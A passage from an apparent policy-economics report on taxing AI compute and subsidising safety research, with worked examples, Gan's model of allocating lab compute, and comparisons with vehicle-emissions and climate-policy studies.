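$$\sigma^{*}=\frac{e_s}{1+2k}=0.50,$$

with a gain of 1.00.

| Subsidy | Gain if a public dollar costs 1.00 | Gain if it costs 1.30 |
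|---|---|---|
| 0.80 on all safety compute | 1.60 | −0.56 |
| 0.31 on all safety compute | 1.01 | 0.39 |
| 0.80 above the starting level | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| 0.50 above the starting level | 1.38 | 1.00 |

The cost of public funds can reverse the ranking of the two instruments. The compute tax gains 1.28 and needs no public money, so it beats the subsidy on all safety compute once a public dollar costs more than about 1.05, and the subsidy on additional safety compute once that cost exceeds about 1.13.

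The reversal depends on how much safety research is worth. For the lab that bears a twentieth of the harm and whose risk depends only on the ratio of capability compute to safety compute, a 95 percent subsidy costs the government 4.4. Raising that money costs society an extra 1.3, which lowers the gain from 11.9 to 10.6. In this case the subsidy is still well worth its cost, and the best compute tax is still zero.

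### Why the revenue is not a free benefit

The money a compute tax raises could replace other taxes. If every dollar it raises saves 30 cents elsewhere, the best rate in the worked example rises from 0.16 to 0.29 and the gain from 1.28 to 6.61. But most of that gain has nothing to do with AI. The best rate would be 0.19 even if no use of compute affected outsiders, and the same reasoning would justify a tax on bread.

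The calculation ignores how the compute tax affects work. Suppose the government collects 10 from a compute tax and cuts income tax by 10. Workers take home 10 more, but labs and other companies raise prices to cover the compute tax, so workers also pay 10 more for what they buy. An hour's work buys no more than before, so nobody has a new reason to work longer, and the expected saving of 3 doesn't occur. Economists call the hoped-for extra gain from the revenue a double dividend.

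Funding the subsidy from compute-tax revenue doesn't make it cheaper either. The tax raises prices, which discourages work, and the government could offset that effect by using the revenue to cut income tax. If it spends the revenue on safety research instead, the effect remains, so a dollar of subsidy still costs $1.30. In the worked example, a compute tax that exempts safety compute gains 2.11. The best subsidy adds 0.39 if it covers all safety compute, or 1.00 if it covers only the increase. It would add 1.60 if public money had no extra cost.

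The revenue is more valuable when the tax falls on profits beyond what was needed to attract investment. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, call such profits rents and explain that taxing them does not discourage investment. Chipmakers may earn large rents during a shortage. The worked example assumes that chipmakers can supply any amount of compute at the same price, so buyers bear the whole tax. But if chip factories are already at full capacity, a tax of 0.16 may lower what the chipmaker receives by 0.16, in which case labs pay the same price as before and do the same research.

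Between these extremes, if supply responds to price as strongly as demand does, the price to labs rises by 0.08 and they use 8 fewer units of compute instead of 16. A tax that falls on chipmakers' rents therefore raises money effectively but does little to reduce danger. When labs do bear the tax, they may pass it on, and Faivre and Cen warn that the burden could reach poorer users and small companies that build products on other firms' models.

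### A tax on production

Other companies also use compute to make things. In 1971, Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that a government should not tax what firms buy from one another, even if it has to use other taxes that distort behaviour. This result, known as production efficiency, holds only if the government can tax final consumption and pure profits.

Suppose a bank can detect fraud with computing that costs 1.00 or with extra staff who cost 1.10. A compute tax of 0.16 raises the cost of computing to 1.16, so the bank hires the staff, and society spends 1.10 on a job it could have done for 1.00. A tax on the bank's services would raise the same money without giving the bank a reason to choose the more expensive method. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, adds that the cost spreads to every product that depends on computing, including new drugs and weather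 forecasts.

Korinek and Lockwood apply this reasoning to two possible stages of AI development. In the first, AI replaces much human work but people still do most of the consuming. Governments should then tax AI services when consumers buy them and exempt purchases by businesses. A compute tax is only a fallback for raising revenue at this stage, because it discourages investment in data centres. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, a shorter version for general readers, compare it to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. The article states that Anthropic had no input.)

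In the second stage, AI systems own most of the capital and reinvest what they earn. A consumption tax would then miss most of the economy, so a tax on AI capital, including compute, becomes the main source of revenue. Korinek and Lockwood compare the problem to harvesting a growing tree. If people value a unit of consumption next year at $\beta$ times a unit today, the best yearly tax in their simplest model is

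$$\tau_K^{*}=1-\beta,$$

or about 4 percent. If people care more about keeping their consumption steady over time, fast growth makes a larger harvest worthwhile. In one example with growth in capital of 20 percent before tax, the best rate is about 11 percent.

None of this settles whether to tax compute because it is dangerous, since *Public Finance in the Age of AI* states in a footnote that it analyses only revenue and leaves out existential risk. Production efficiency is not a reason to avoid taxing an input that harms outsiders. A tax on coal smoke, for example, makes production more efficient once the harm from the smoke is counted. The efficiency argument does apply to harmless uses of compute, so it supports refunds for the bank's fraud detection. Korinek and Lockwood recommend exempting AI development from a compute tax, but a tax meant to reduce danger would have to cover development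 that makes models more capable.

Penalties can also suppress useful innovation. Han and colleagues (2021), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, model a race in which each developer can take safety precautions or skip them to move faster. When the risk is low enough, society can be better off if developers skip some precautions, and penalties for doing so then cause over-regulation. Rewarding careful developers avoids this drawback and in some cases makes development both faster and safer.

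In that model, whoever gives out the penalties and rewards can see which developers took the precautions, but a tax authority that can observe only chips could not. A flat compute tax would slow careful and careless developers alike, while a subsidy could reward a developer who only claimed to be careful. The model also leaves out the cost of public funds, which applies to rewards but not to penalties.

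### Research that moves abroad

A compute tax in one country may push some research into another. In the worked example, as calculated earlier, the best tax falls from 0.16 to 0.08 if half of the displaced research reappears abroad. A government that keeps the rate at 0.16 gains nothing, because the remaining improvement in safety is worth 1.28, and labs and customers lose the same amount on top of the tax they pay. At 0.08 the gain is 0.32, a quarter of what the best tax would achieve if no research moved abroad.

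*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, goes further and argues that an American tax would not slow AI worldwide at all. It cites companies already looking for data-centre sites in Brazil and Mexico. The argument holds only if every chip that the tax drives out of the United States does the same work somewhere else. That is plausible for a year or two if factories sell every chip they can make, since a chip an American lab doesn't buy will go to another buyer. Over a longer period, lower demand would lead to fewer factories and fewer chips.

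Faivre and Cen point out that firms don't always respond to a tax gradually. A lab may keep all its data centres at home until the tax exceeds the cost of moving, then move a large project at once. They suggest taxing consumption as a partial answer, because customers are harder to move than data centres. But a consumption tax would fall on the compute that serves customers and miss capability research, which can take place far from them.

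A subsidy doesn't drive research abroad, but one country's taxpayers bear the cost while people everywhere share the benefit. If a government counts only the benefit to its own citizens, and they receive a quarter of the total, the value of safety compute in the worked example falls from 0.8 to 0.2 per unit. With a cost of public funds of 1.30, a subsidy on all safety compute is then no longer worthwhile, and the best subsidy on additional compute falls to 0.13. Counting only citizens also lowers the best compute tax from 0.16 to 0.04, even if no research moves abroad.

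### The compute-tax debate of 2026

Most supporters of a compute tax in 2026 wanted it for reasons other than safety. PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes the tax as a response to lost jobs and concentrated wealth. Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, argued that the biggest AI companies pay too little tax for the wealth they create and absorb, and that revenue from an AI tax should go directly to ordinary people. Korinek told the Journal that the idea had been confined to "very select circles" half a year earlier.

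Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* divides supporters of a compute tax into two groups. One wants to slow AI down to limit job losses and other disruption. The other expects taxes on wages to bring in less revenue and wants another source to make up for it. Gordon and Patel explain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that these aims conflict. A tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves little to tax, so one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI.

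In the worked example, the tax that raises the most money is 0.50 per unit, while the best tax for safety is 0.16. The higher tax brings in 25 rather than 13.4, but leaves society 4.5 worse off than no tax. Albrecht notes that the loss from a tax grows with the square of its rate, so a narrow tax is an expensive way to raise large sums. Doubling the rate from 0.16 to 0.32 quadruples what labs and customers lose on top of the tax they pay, from 1.28 to 5.12.

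ITIF doubts that the government needs a replacement for taxes on wages. It calculates that labour's share of income would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before American tax revenue declined, whereas the share has fallen by about 0.1 percent a year over the past 73 years. This record is reassuring about ordinary automation, but it provides little evidence about machines that could do almost all paid work, the case Korinek and Lockwood consider.

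Gordon and Patel doubt that a narrow AI tax could do much for the public finances. They cite projections in which American federal debt still rises over the next three decades, but by 39 to 49 percentage points of GDP less than currently forecast, because AI speeds up growth. They would rather tax income from capital more effectively.

Economists have also proposed better ways to protect workers. Erik Brynjolfsson told the Journal that companies pay more tax, including payroll tax, when they employ people than when they replace them with machines, and he suggested fixing that imbalance first. Korinek and Lockwood accept that taxes on machines can sometimes steer inventors towards tools that help workers, but they expect this to stop working once human labour loses most of its value.

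Supporters who want to slow AI have a more direct case for a compute tax. The economist Simon Johnson, whom Albrecht quotes from the Journal, called it a sensible way to slow automation. Albrecht agrees that it would slow automation but objects that this makes society poorer. Neither addresses whether slower development would prevent a catastrophe, and the answer affects which objections matter.

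A tax meant to reduce danger can work while raising little revenue, since labs might pay little because they had stopped doing dangerous research. A true windfall tax on profits leaves investment unchanged, so it looks better than a compute tax to anyone who wants revenue, but it would also leave capability research unchanged.

Relocation and the cost to harmless users remain serious objections, as does Albrecht's point that compute may benefit outsiders. Companies that buy chips may help the whole industry learn to make better ones, and new uses of computing may inspire inventions elsewhere. If each unit of compute brought outsiders a benefit of 0.10, the best tax in the worked example would fall from 0.16 to 0.06, and a benefit above 0.16 would justify a subsidy. Albrecht distrusts such estimates because people can invent a benefit or a harm to support any policy, a problem that also applies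 to any proposed rate for a danger tax.

### Collecting a compute tax

Faivre and Cen see ease of administration as one of the main attractions of taxing AI. Companies already file tax returns, and governments already employ auditors who can check them against other records. A small company can use its existing accountant instead of hiring a team to comply with new AI rules. In the United States, tax bills can also pass the Senate by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other bills need enough votes to overcome a filibuster.

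It is hard to choose a tax base that covers research and that labs can't easily avoid. A tax on tokens sold to customers would miss most of the work of building a model. A sales tax on rented compute would cover both research and serving customers, but labs could avoid it by building their own data centres. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing all data-centre use, including a company's use of its own centres, at a fixed amount per unit.

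Electricity is easier to measure. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. An electricity tax applies to both rented and privately owned machines, but it also applies to ordinary computing, and the tax on the same research falls as chips become more efficient. The data-centre operator would pay it first and then probably pass it on to the lab.

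If the law taxes only AI, someone has to define AI. A company may train a model from scratch, adapt someone else's, or only write prompts for one. Faivre and Cen suggest using companies' own advertising as a test. A company that marketed an AI product would pay tax on all of its data-centre use. This would be simple, but it could tax a company that exaggerated its use of AI and miss one that kept its best model for internal research.

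Exemptions would attract lobbying. AI companies have money and technical expertise, while the people the tax protects are numerous and poorly organised. A two-part instrument depends on refunds for customer service and safety research, so it gives lobbyists more definitions to fight over than a flat tax does. Faivre and Cen also warn that companies may treat a tax as permission to continue. That is acceptable if the tax is set correctly, because labs should continue any research worth more than its full cost. It is a serious drawback if the rate is too low or if no payment could justify the risk.

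Tax revenue could help with some of these problems. Faivre and Cen suggest that an AI tax could pay for auditors and testing, much as fees on American tobacco companies support the agency that regulates them. This spending costs $1.30 per dollar, like any other spending, but it would also help the government see what it is taxing or subsidising.

### Who should give up compute for safety research?

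Part of the cost of safety research is the other work that the same chips could have done. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan asks whether the chips for additional safety research should come from serving customers or from capability research. In his model, a regulator decides how one lab divides its compute during an 18-month dangerous period, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Both figures are the same as in his model of racing labs.

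Gan measures the cost in lost services to customers, which makes the two sources comparable. In the main case, customers may lose 11.5 percent of the services they would normally receive during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If they lose the full amount at a constant rate, their share of compute falls from 45 to 35.2 percent and the safety share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 57.7 percent.

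The regulator then considers moving one more percentage point of compute into safety. If that compute comes from customers, they lose some service now, but capability research stays on schedule. If it comes from capability research, the lab finishes 0.11 months later. The delay gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, but it also exposes society to the risks of each level for longer. At Gan's baseline, taking the compute from capability research reduces the hazard by 25 percent more than taking it from customers.

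But delay also hurts customers, who have to wait for better models and perhaps for the chips that capability research will free up when it finishes. The table converts Gan's results into the effect of moving one percentage point of compute.

| Source of the extra safety compute | Fall in the chance of catastrophe | Services customers lose | Risk reduction per 1% of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
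| Customers | 1.4 points | 1.3% | 1.1 points |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all its chips | 1.7 points | 2.1% | 0.8 points |
| Capability research, if customers can later use none of its chips | 1.7 points | 1.2% | 1.5 points |

The answer therefore depends on what share of the lab's compute can serve customers once the frontier work is complete. If that share is above the break-even point of 63.5 percent, a delay hurts customers so much that they are better off giving up some compute now. If it is lower, some compute should also come from capability research. The share rises to 95 percent if all the released chips can serve customers and stays at 45 percent if none can. It could stay at 45 percent because chips and buildings designed for training may not be suitable for serving customers, a risk that Anthropic mentions in its stock-market filing.

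### What moves the threshold

Gan's threshold is sensitive to several assumptions. A higher threshold favours taking compute from capability research.

| Change from the baseline | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Capability research uses 65% of compute instead of 50% | 97.4% |
| Capability research uses 35% of compute | 46.6% |
| Three quarters of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, instead of half | 75.2% |
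| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |
| Extra customer compute loses its value faster | 239.9% |
| Extra customer compute loses its value more slowly | 42.9% |
| Customers may lose three times as much service | 106.5% |
| The dangerous period lasts 36 months instead of 18 | 60.9% |

When capability research already uses most of the compute, losing one percentage point hardly delays it, so it becomes the better place to take compute from. Slowing research also looks better when safety researchers can learn a lot without dedicated compute, since they benefit from the extra time whatever their budget. When safety research is unproductive, the extra time mainly prolongs exposure to danger.

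The two rows on customer compute change how quickly the value of additional compute falls. The baseline assumes that four times as much compute is worth twice as much to customers. Customers therefore lose more value with each further unit taken from them, so a larger sacrifice shifts the burden towards research. A threshold above 100 percent means that taking compute from capability research sacrifices less value than taking it from customers, however many chips customers could later use.

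Gan applies the result to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, when at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Under the model, compute for safety should come from capability research once research takes more than 64 percent of compute spending, regardless of what customers can later use. On those figures, Anthropic should free up compute for safety by slowing capability research, but the case is weakened because the 73 percent also includes free users, safety research and the company's own use of its models. In 2025 the figure was at least 62 percent, just below the cut-off.

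This result complicates the earlier case for exempting customer compute from a tax. In the worked example, each unit of capability research did a fixed amount of harm that the tax could prevent, while customer compute did none. In Gan's model, the lab eventually reaches the same capability however slowly it works, so slowing research helps mainly by giving safety researchers more time. Customers also benefit when research finishes sooner. Exempting customer compute is therefore most valuable when the tax prevents dangerous research altogether, or when research already takes most of a lab's compute.

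Gan doesn't compare taxes with subsidies. In his model, the regulator can tell the three uses apart and sets their shares directly, and the lab has no profit motive. The model measures lost services without prices, so it can't show how shareholders and customers would split the cost.

### Why the spending should come early

Doing the safety research earlier cuts the chance of catastrophe from 57.7 to 51 percent with the same loss of service to customers. The best plan Gan finds starts with more than a third of all compute in safety research and reduces that share in steps, back to 5 percent by halfway to the final level of capability. All the extra compute is taken from serving customers, and capability research keeps its 50 percent throughout. Letting the regulator slow research as well would reduce the chance of catastrophe by at most another 0.9 percentage points. If the chance of catastrophe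 at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the early plan lowers it to about 14 percent.

A much simpler plan does almost as well. The lab gives 25.8 percent of its compute to safety until it is 30 percent of the way to the final level, then returns to 5 percent. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 52.1 percent.

Early knowledge is more valuable because it reduces every later danger, while knowledge gained in the last month reduces only that month's danger. Customers also lose less from an early cut because the lab starts with fewer chips and weaker models, so a tenth of its compute provides much less service in the first month than in the last.

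The second reason depends on an assumption that may be wrong. In Gan's model, safety learning depends on the share of compute it receives, so researchers learn as much from 10 percent of a small stock as from 10 percent of a large one. If learning depended partly on the amount of compute, waiting for a larger stock would be more attractive. Waiting would also make sense if the productivity of safety research grew fast enough, perhaps because researchers need to study stronger models or can use them as assistants. In the baseline, the safety share should rise relative to the customer share only if that productivity grows by more than 5.5 percent a month.

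A subsidy that followed Gan's plan would start high and fall, the reverse of a phased compute tax. The high early share would also take less money than it might seem, because compute doubles every six months in his scenario. A third of the lab's chips in the first month is only about 4 percent of the chips it has in month 18.

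## What happened when pollution policy faced the same choice?

Governments have long wanted to tax car exhaust but have been unable to measure it reliably. They could tax petrol or engines instead, or subsidise cleaner equipment. Economists have worked out how much of the benefit of an ideal exhaust tax these substitutes capture, and have done the same for climate policies that do not put a price on carbon.

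### Taxing cars when exhaust cannot be metered

A tax on each gram of exhaust would influence every decision that affects pollution, including how far people drive and what car they buy. But Fullerton and West explain that fitting meters to millions of existing cars would cost too much, and that roadside sensors cannot reliably tell a car that is usually dirty from one that is usually clean. Emissions also depend on driving style, and a car driven aggressively can emit almost 20 times as much carbon monoxide per mile as one driven normally.

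Fullerton and West (1999), in *Can Taxes on Cars and on Gasoline Mimic an Unavailable Tax*, replace the exhaust tax with a petrol tax, a tax on engine size and a subsidy for pollution-control equipment such as catalytic converters. Suppose that all drivers are identical. Each drives $m$ miles in a car that emits $E$ grams a mile and travels $M$ miles on a gallon, and each gram does damage $\delta$. The right petrol tax is the damage from burning one gallon,

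$$t_{\text{petrol}}=\delta E M.$$

If $E_z$ and $M_z$ are the effects of one more unit of engine size on emissions per mile and miles per gallon, the right tax on engine size is

$$t_{\text{size}}=\delta m\left(E_z+\frac{E\,M_z}{M}\right).$$

The first term is the damage from the dirtier engine. The second is negative because a larger engine burns more petrol, so its owner already pays for part of the damage at the pump. If a larger engine raises emissions per mile by 10 percent and cuts miles per gallon by 10 percent, the two terms cancel and engine size needs no tax. If fuel economy falls by a larger percentage than emissions rise, the government should subsidise large engines.

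The same formula gives a subsidy for pollution-control equipment. With all three rates in place, drivers make the same choices as they would under a tax on exhaust, even though nobody measures the exhaust.

The subsidy fails if drivers gain nothing from the equipment. Nobody will install it unless the government pays the entire cost, and drivers then don't care how much they install. A legal requirement works better in that case. The same problem would affect safety research at a lab that bore none of the harm from a disaster. The ideal subsidy would be 100 percent, and the lab would have no reason to choose one amount of research over another.

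### Why differences between drivers matter

A uniform petrol tax no longer matches the exhaust tax once cars emit different amounts per gallon, because all drivers pay the same rate at the pump. Suppose each gram does 0.76 cents of damage. A car that emits 2 grams a mile and travels 20 miles on a gallon releases 40 grams per gallon, so the right petrol tax is 30 cents a gallon. An old car that emits 6 grams a mile and travels 15 miles on a gallon releases 90 grams, so the right tax is 68 cents.

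A petrol tax that was higher for dirtier cars would account for differences in how much cars pollute, but drivers could avoid it by siphoning petrol from clean cars into dirty ones. The right tax on engine size depends on how far each person drives, which would give people a reason to wind back their odometers.

To find out how much net benefit is lost under uniform rates, Fullerton and West used data on 1,261 individuals and their cars from a 1994 survey of American household spending. They estimated each car's emissions and fuel economy from California's tests of 342 vehicles, then searched for the rates that gave the largest net benefit. They had no data on pollution-control equipment, so their simulation instead subsidises newer cars, which emit less per mile.

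| Policy | Share of the ideal tax's gain | Fall in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on exhaust | 100% | 42.7% |
| Best uniform combination of all three | 71% | 32.1% |
| Petrol tax alone | 62% | 28.8% |
| Subsidies without a petrol tax | 20% | 9.8% |

The best combination includes a petrol tax of 27 cents a gallon and a subsidy of about 11 percent of the yearly cost of a car's newness. It also includes a tiny subsidy for engine size, because larger engines discourage driving by making each mile more expensive, but this adds almost nothing to the gain.

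The exhaust tax cuts pollution the most, yet people drive more under it, averaging 2,850 miles a quarter compared with 2,693 under the best combination. It discourages driving most in the dirtiest cars, while the petrol tax also discourages people whose driving does little harm.

A government that set all three rates as if every driver were average would achieve 61.5 percent of the ideal gain, slightly less than it would with a well-chosen petrol tax alone. The rates need to reflect how drivers differ. For example, people who drive more tend to have newer cars with smaller engines, so a typical mile is driven in a newer car with a smaller engine than average.

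The 62 percent figure is fairly stable, ranging from 58 to 63 percent when drivers are half as willing, or one and a half times as willing, to switch between driving and other spending. But Fullerton and West chose the damage per gram so that the best petrol tax would be close to the existing one, so their results compare instruments and do not show how high the tax should be. The results also leave out who pays. *Public Finance Solutions to Vehicle Emissions Problems in California* (Fullerton and West, 2003) finds that a subsidy for new vehicles would favour richer households.

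### Cutting carbon emissions without taxing them

The obstacle to taxing carbon dioxide is usually political. A power company can calculate its emissions from the fuel it burns, but voters dislike higher energy prices, so governments often subsidise clean energy instead.

*Environmental and technology policies for climate mitigation* (Fischer and Newell, 2008) compares six policies in a model of American electricity. The model has a five-year stage followed by a twenty-year stage. Power comes from coal, gas and renewable sources, with nuclear and hydroelectric power held constant. Renewable power gets cheaper through research and experience, but a company captures only half the benefit of what it learns. Each policy is set to cut total emissions by 4.8 percent, the cut that a carbon price of $7 a ton achieves.

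| Policy | Cost compared with a carbon price | Emissions, first five years | Emissions, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon price | 1.0 | −4.2% | −5.0% |
| Limit on average emissions per unit of power | 1.4 | −3.9% | −5.1% |
| Tax on all fossil-fuel power | 1.6 | −3.7% | −5.1% |
| Required share of renewable power | 2.0 | −2.9% | −5.3% |
| Subsidy for renewable power | 2.5 | −2.9% | −5.3% |
| Subsidy for renewable-energy research | 12.5 | −0.4% | −5.9% |

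The carbon price costs society 0.24 billion dollars a year, before counting the benefit to the climate. It gives power companies a reason to replace coal with gas, which emits less than half as much carbon per unit of electricity. It also encourages customers to use less power and makes renewable sources more profitable. The research subsidy does none of this directly, so emissions hardly fall until research has made renewable power cheap enough to replace fossil fuels without other help. Reaching that point requires the government to pay 88 percent of research costs, and research to grow to about 41 times its normal level.

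The tax on all fossil-fuel power most closely resembles a flat compute tax because it charges coal and gas at the same rate. In the first five years, it cuts gas power by 11.5 percent but coal power by only 2.7 percent, although coal is much dirtier. The carbon price instead cuts coal power by 5.7 percent and raises gas power by 7.6 percent. A broad tax can therefore mainly cut the less harmful activity, as a compute tax would if customers responded to it more strongly than researchers did.

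Fischer and Newell vary their assumptions in eleven ways. The research subsidy is the most expensive policy every time, costing between 3.5 and 44 times as much as the carbon price. It compares best when companies capture little of the benefit of their own research, because it then also corrects their underinvestment in research.

A moderate research subsidy is worthwhile. At a rate of 50 percent, it brings a net gain of about 0.2 billion dollars a year because other companies benefit from the research, but it cuts emissions by only 1.4 percent. Adding a small subsidy for renewable power and a carbon price of 4.50 dollars achieves the full 4.8 percent cut. The three policies together bring a slight gain instead of a cost, and the carbon price is 36 percent lower than it would have to be without the subsidies.

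Fischer and Newell study a modest emissions cut made over a couple of decades with existing technology. They note that research subsidies may matter more when deep cuts depend on a breakthrough.

### Changing what researchers work on

Early climate models took technological progress as given and recommended a gradually rising carbon tax, according to the review chapter *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*. That advice can change if policy also affects which technologies researchers improve.

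*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy in which companies make goods from clean and dirty inputs, and research can improve either one. If the two inputs are close enough substitutes, temporary taxes and subsidies can redirect research towards the clean input and make growth sustainable. The best policy combines a carbon tax with a research subsidy, because a government that used only the tax to cut emissions and redirect research would have to set it too high.

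In this model, the longer a government waits to redirect research, the longer it must pay the subsidy, because dirty technology keeps improving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clean energy costs 100 and dirty energy 50, and that research lowers the cost of whichever technology it studies by 7 percent a year. If all research moves to clean energy now, clean energy catches up in just under ten years. If research first spends five more years on dirty energy, catching up then takes almost fifteen years. Once clean energy has caught up, the government can end the subsidy, because clean energy is the more profitable one to improve.

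Prices appear to steer research. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion and colleagues studied patents by car companies across 80 countries over several decades. Companies that faced higher fuel prices, including tax, patented more clean technology, such as electric and hydrogen vehicles, and less combustion-engine technology. Companies also tended to continue with the kind of technology they had developed in the past.

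### Can subsidies replace a carbon price for good?

In *Renewable energy subsidies*, Kalkuhl, Edenhofer and Lessmann (2013) study a government that must limit total emissions but cannot price carbon properly. Their model covers the world economy and lets owners of fossil fuels decide when to sell. In a 2011 version, Kalkuhl and colleagues find that never having a carbon price makes the limit several times as expensive to meet, even with the best possible renewable subsidy. A subsidy lowers the price of energy, so people use more of it, and fossil-fuel owners can respond by cutting their own prices or selling sooner.

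A temporary subsidy does much better. Kalkuhl and colleagues find that if carbon pricing eventually replaces the subsidy, there are only small losses compared with pricing carbon throughout, and energy prices are lower. This supports starting with the popular policy and adding the unpopular one later, provided the second step happens.

### America's clean-energy subsidies

In August 2022, the United States passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidised clean technology on a very large scale without a general price on carbon. It gave tax credits for wind and solar power, batteries, electric cars and other clean technology. *Emissions and energy impacts of the Inflation Reduction Act* (Bistline, Blanford and colleagues, 2023) compared results from nine energy models. They projected that American emissions in 2035 would be 43 to 48 percent below their 2005 level with the Act, and 27 to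 35 percent below without it.

Congress put no overall limit on most of the Inflation Reduction Act's tax credits, so their cost depended on how many people claimed them. Official forecasters first estimated the cost at about 270 billion dollars over ten years. *Economic Implications of the Climate Provisions of the Inflation Reduction Act* (Bistline, Mehrotra and Wolfram, 2023) put it at about 780 billion by 2031.

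Much of the Inflation Reduction Act's money for electric cars went to people who would have bought one anyway. The full credit was 7,500 dollars per car, but *The Effects of "Buy American"* (Allcott and colleagues, 2024) estimates that, compared with the credits it replaced, the Act cost taxpayers about 32,000 dollars for each additional electric car sold.

In July 2025, Congress cut the programme short, ending the credit for buying an electric car that September instead of in 2032. To qualify for credits, new wind and solar farms had to start construction within a year or be running by the end of 2027, though credits for some other technologies, such as nuclear power, lasted longer. Electric-car sales reached a record in the last quarter before the deadline and then fell sharply. The 2035 forecasts assumed the credits would continue, so they overstate what the Act will achieve.

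Repealing a subsidy frees money, and the savings from the 2025 repeal helped pay for tax cuts in the same law. Repealing a tax leaves a gap in the budget, which should make taxes harder to abolish, but the record is mixed. Sweden has taxed carbon since 1991, while Australia abolished its carbon price in 2014 after two years. Canada ended its consumer carbon charge in 2025, even though most households had received rebates from it. Because of those rebates, the government had little revenue to lose.

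The American case is stronger evidence against counting on a later switch from subsidies to a tax, because the subsidies shrank and no carbon price replaced them. But the wind farms built with the credits still produce power, whereas a carbon tax stops discouraging emissions on the day it ends. Safety research would also remain useful after its subsidy ended, at least until newer models made the findings out of date.

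### Safety research is not like a wind farm

Renewable power reduces pollution by replacing fossil-fuel power. In Fischer and Newell's model, each extra unit of subsidised renewable power replaces about 0.9 units of fossil-fuel power in the first five years. Safety research may instead encourage capability research, because labs may develop AI faster when they feel safer.

Safety research, however, can make every unit of capability research less dangerous, much as a catalytic converter makes a car's exhaust cleaner. A wind farm doesn't clean the smoke from the coal plants that remain. Safety research can therefore do good without outcompeting capability research, so the twelvefold cost of the renewable-research subsidy is a poor guide to the cost of a safety subsidy.

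The car study is the better comparison, and it is less encouraging about subsidies. A subsidy alone achieved 95 percent of the ideal gain in the example of the lab that bears a twentieth of the harm, but only 20 percent for cars. The gain was small because the subsidy didn't make cars clean enough, not because people drove more. Driving rose just 0.3 percent when the government subsidised newer cars alone. Subsidies might also speed up labs more than they increased driving, since the racing labs in Gan's model speed up when safety research improves.

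A safety subsidy also can't be temporary in the way a clean-energy subsidy might be. Clean energy can eventually become cheaper than dirty energy and sell without help, but safety research won't replace capability research, and a lab will spend too little on safety for as long as it bears little of the harm. Withdrawing funding early, as happened in the United States, would therefore be a greater problem for AI.

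A more directly applicable result from climate policy is that a tax can be lower when it is combined with a research subsidy, as in the earlier example of a tax on capability compute.

### Sudden harm and missing measurements

Because climate damage builds up slowly, Fischer and Newell can treat a ton of carbon avoided in the second stage as a substitute for a ton avoided in the first. A policy that does nothing for five years costs more but can still meet its target. Better safety research in the tenth year would not reduce the harm from an AI disaster in the third. The slow start of a research subsidy, already a drawback in the climate models, is therefore a more serious one for AI.

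Sudden harm also weakens the usual case for taxes. In 1974, the economist Martin Weitzman compared a tax with a limit on quantity when the government is unsure how firms will respond. If each additional unit does about the same harm, a tax is usually better, because allowing slightly too many units does only slightly too much harm. If harm rises steeply beyond some point, a limit is safer. Over a few years, each additional tonne of carbon does about the same harm, which favours a tax. A limit would suit AI better if danger rose sharply above a certain level of capability, but only if the government knew roughly where that level was.

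Governments can also see whether a carbon policy is working, and raise the tax if emissions stay high. Fullerton and West could calculate the 62 percent figure only because California had tested hundreds of cars and recorded their emissions. Nobody can run a similar test to find how much a unit of compute adds to the chance of catastrophe. Years without a disaster might mean that the tax was right, or only that a risky industry had been lucky.

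### How good a proxy is compute?

Burning a gallon of petrol releases almost the same amount of carbon dioxide in any car, so fuel use is a nearly perfect proxy for carbon dioxide emissions. It is a rougher proxy for the pollutants Fullerton and West studied, such as nitrogen oxides, because the amount released per gallon varies from car to car. Compute is an even rougher proxy for dangerous AI development, since the same chips are used for both dangerous and harmless work.

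The table compares the car results with the earlier worked example of a compute tax, first with 50 percent of compute in capability research and then with the 69 percent that Anthropic's accounts suggest. The figure for harm per unit of AI research is invented, so only the car figures are based on data. In the last column, safety compute is exempt from the tax.

| Case | Tax on the proxy alone | Subsidy alone | Both |
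|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 62% | 20% | 71% |
| AI, 50% of compute in capability research | 23% | 29% | 66% |
| AI, 69% of compute in capability research | 44% | 19% | 77% |

Each figure is a share of the gain from the ideal policy. Based on the car study, a government would start with the tax. That ranking doesn't carry over to AI, where the better starting policy depends on how labs divide their compute and on how much safety research reduces the danger of capability research.

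The case for using both instruments carries over to AI, and may be stronger there. For cars, adding subsidies to the petrol tax gains only 9 percentage points, because petrol was already a fairly good proxy for pollution. In the two AI cases, using both instruments gains 33 to 37 points more than using the better one alone. Part of that gain comes from exempting safety compute, which requires the government to recognise safety research, a much harder task than checking a car's age.
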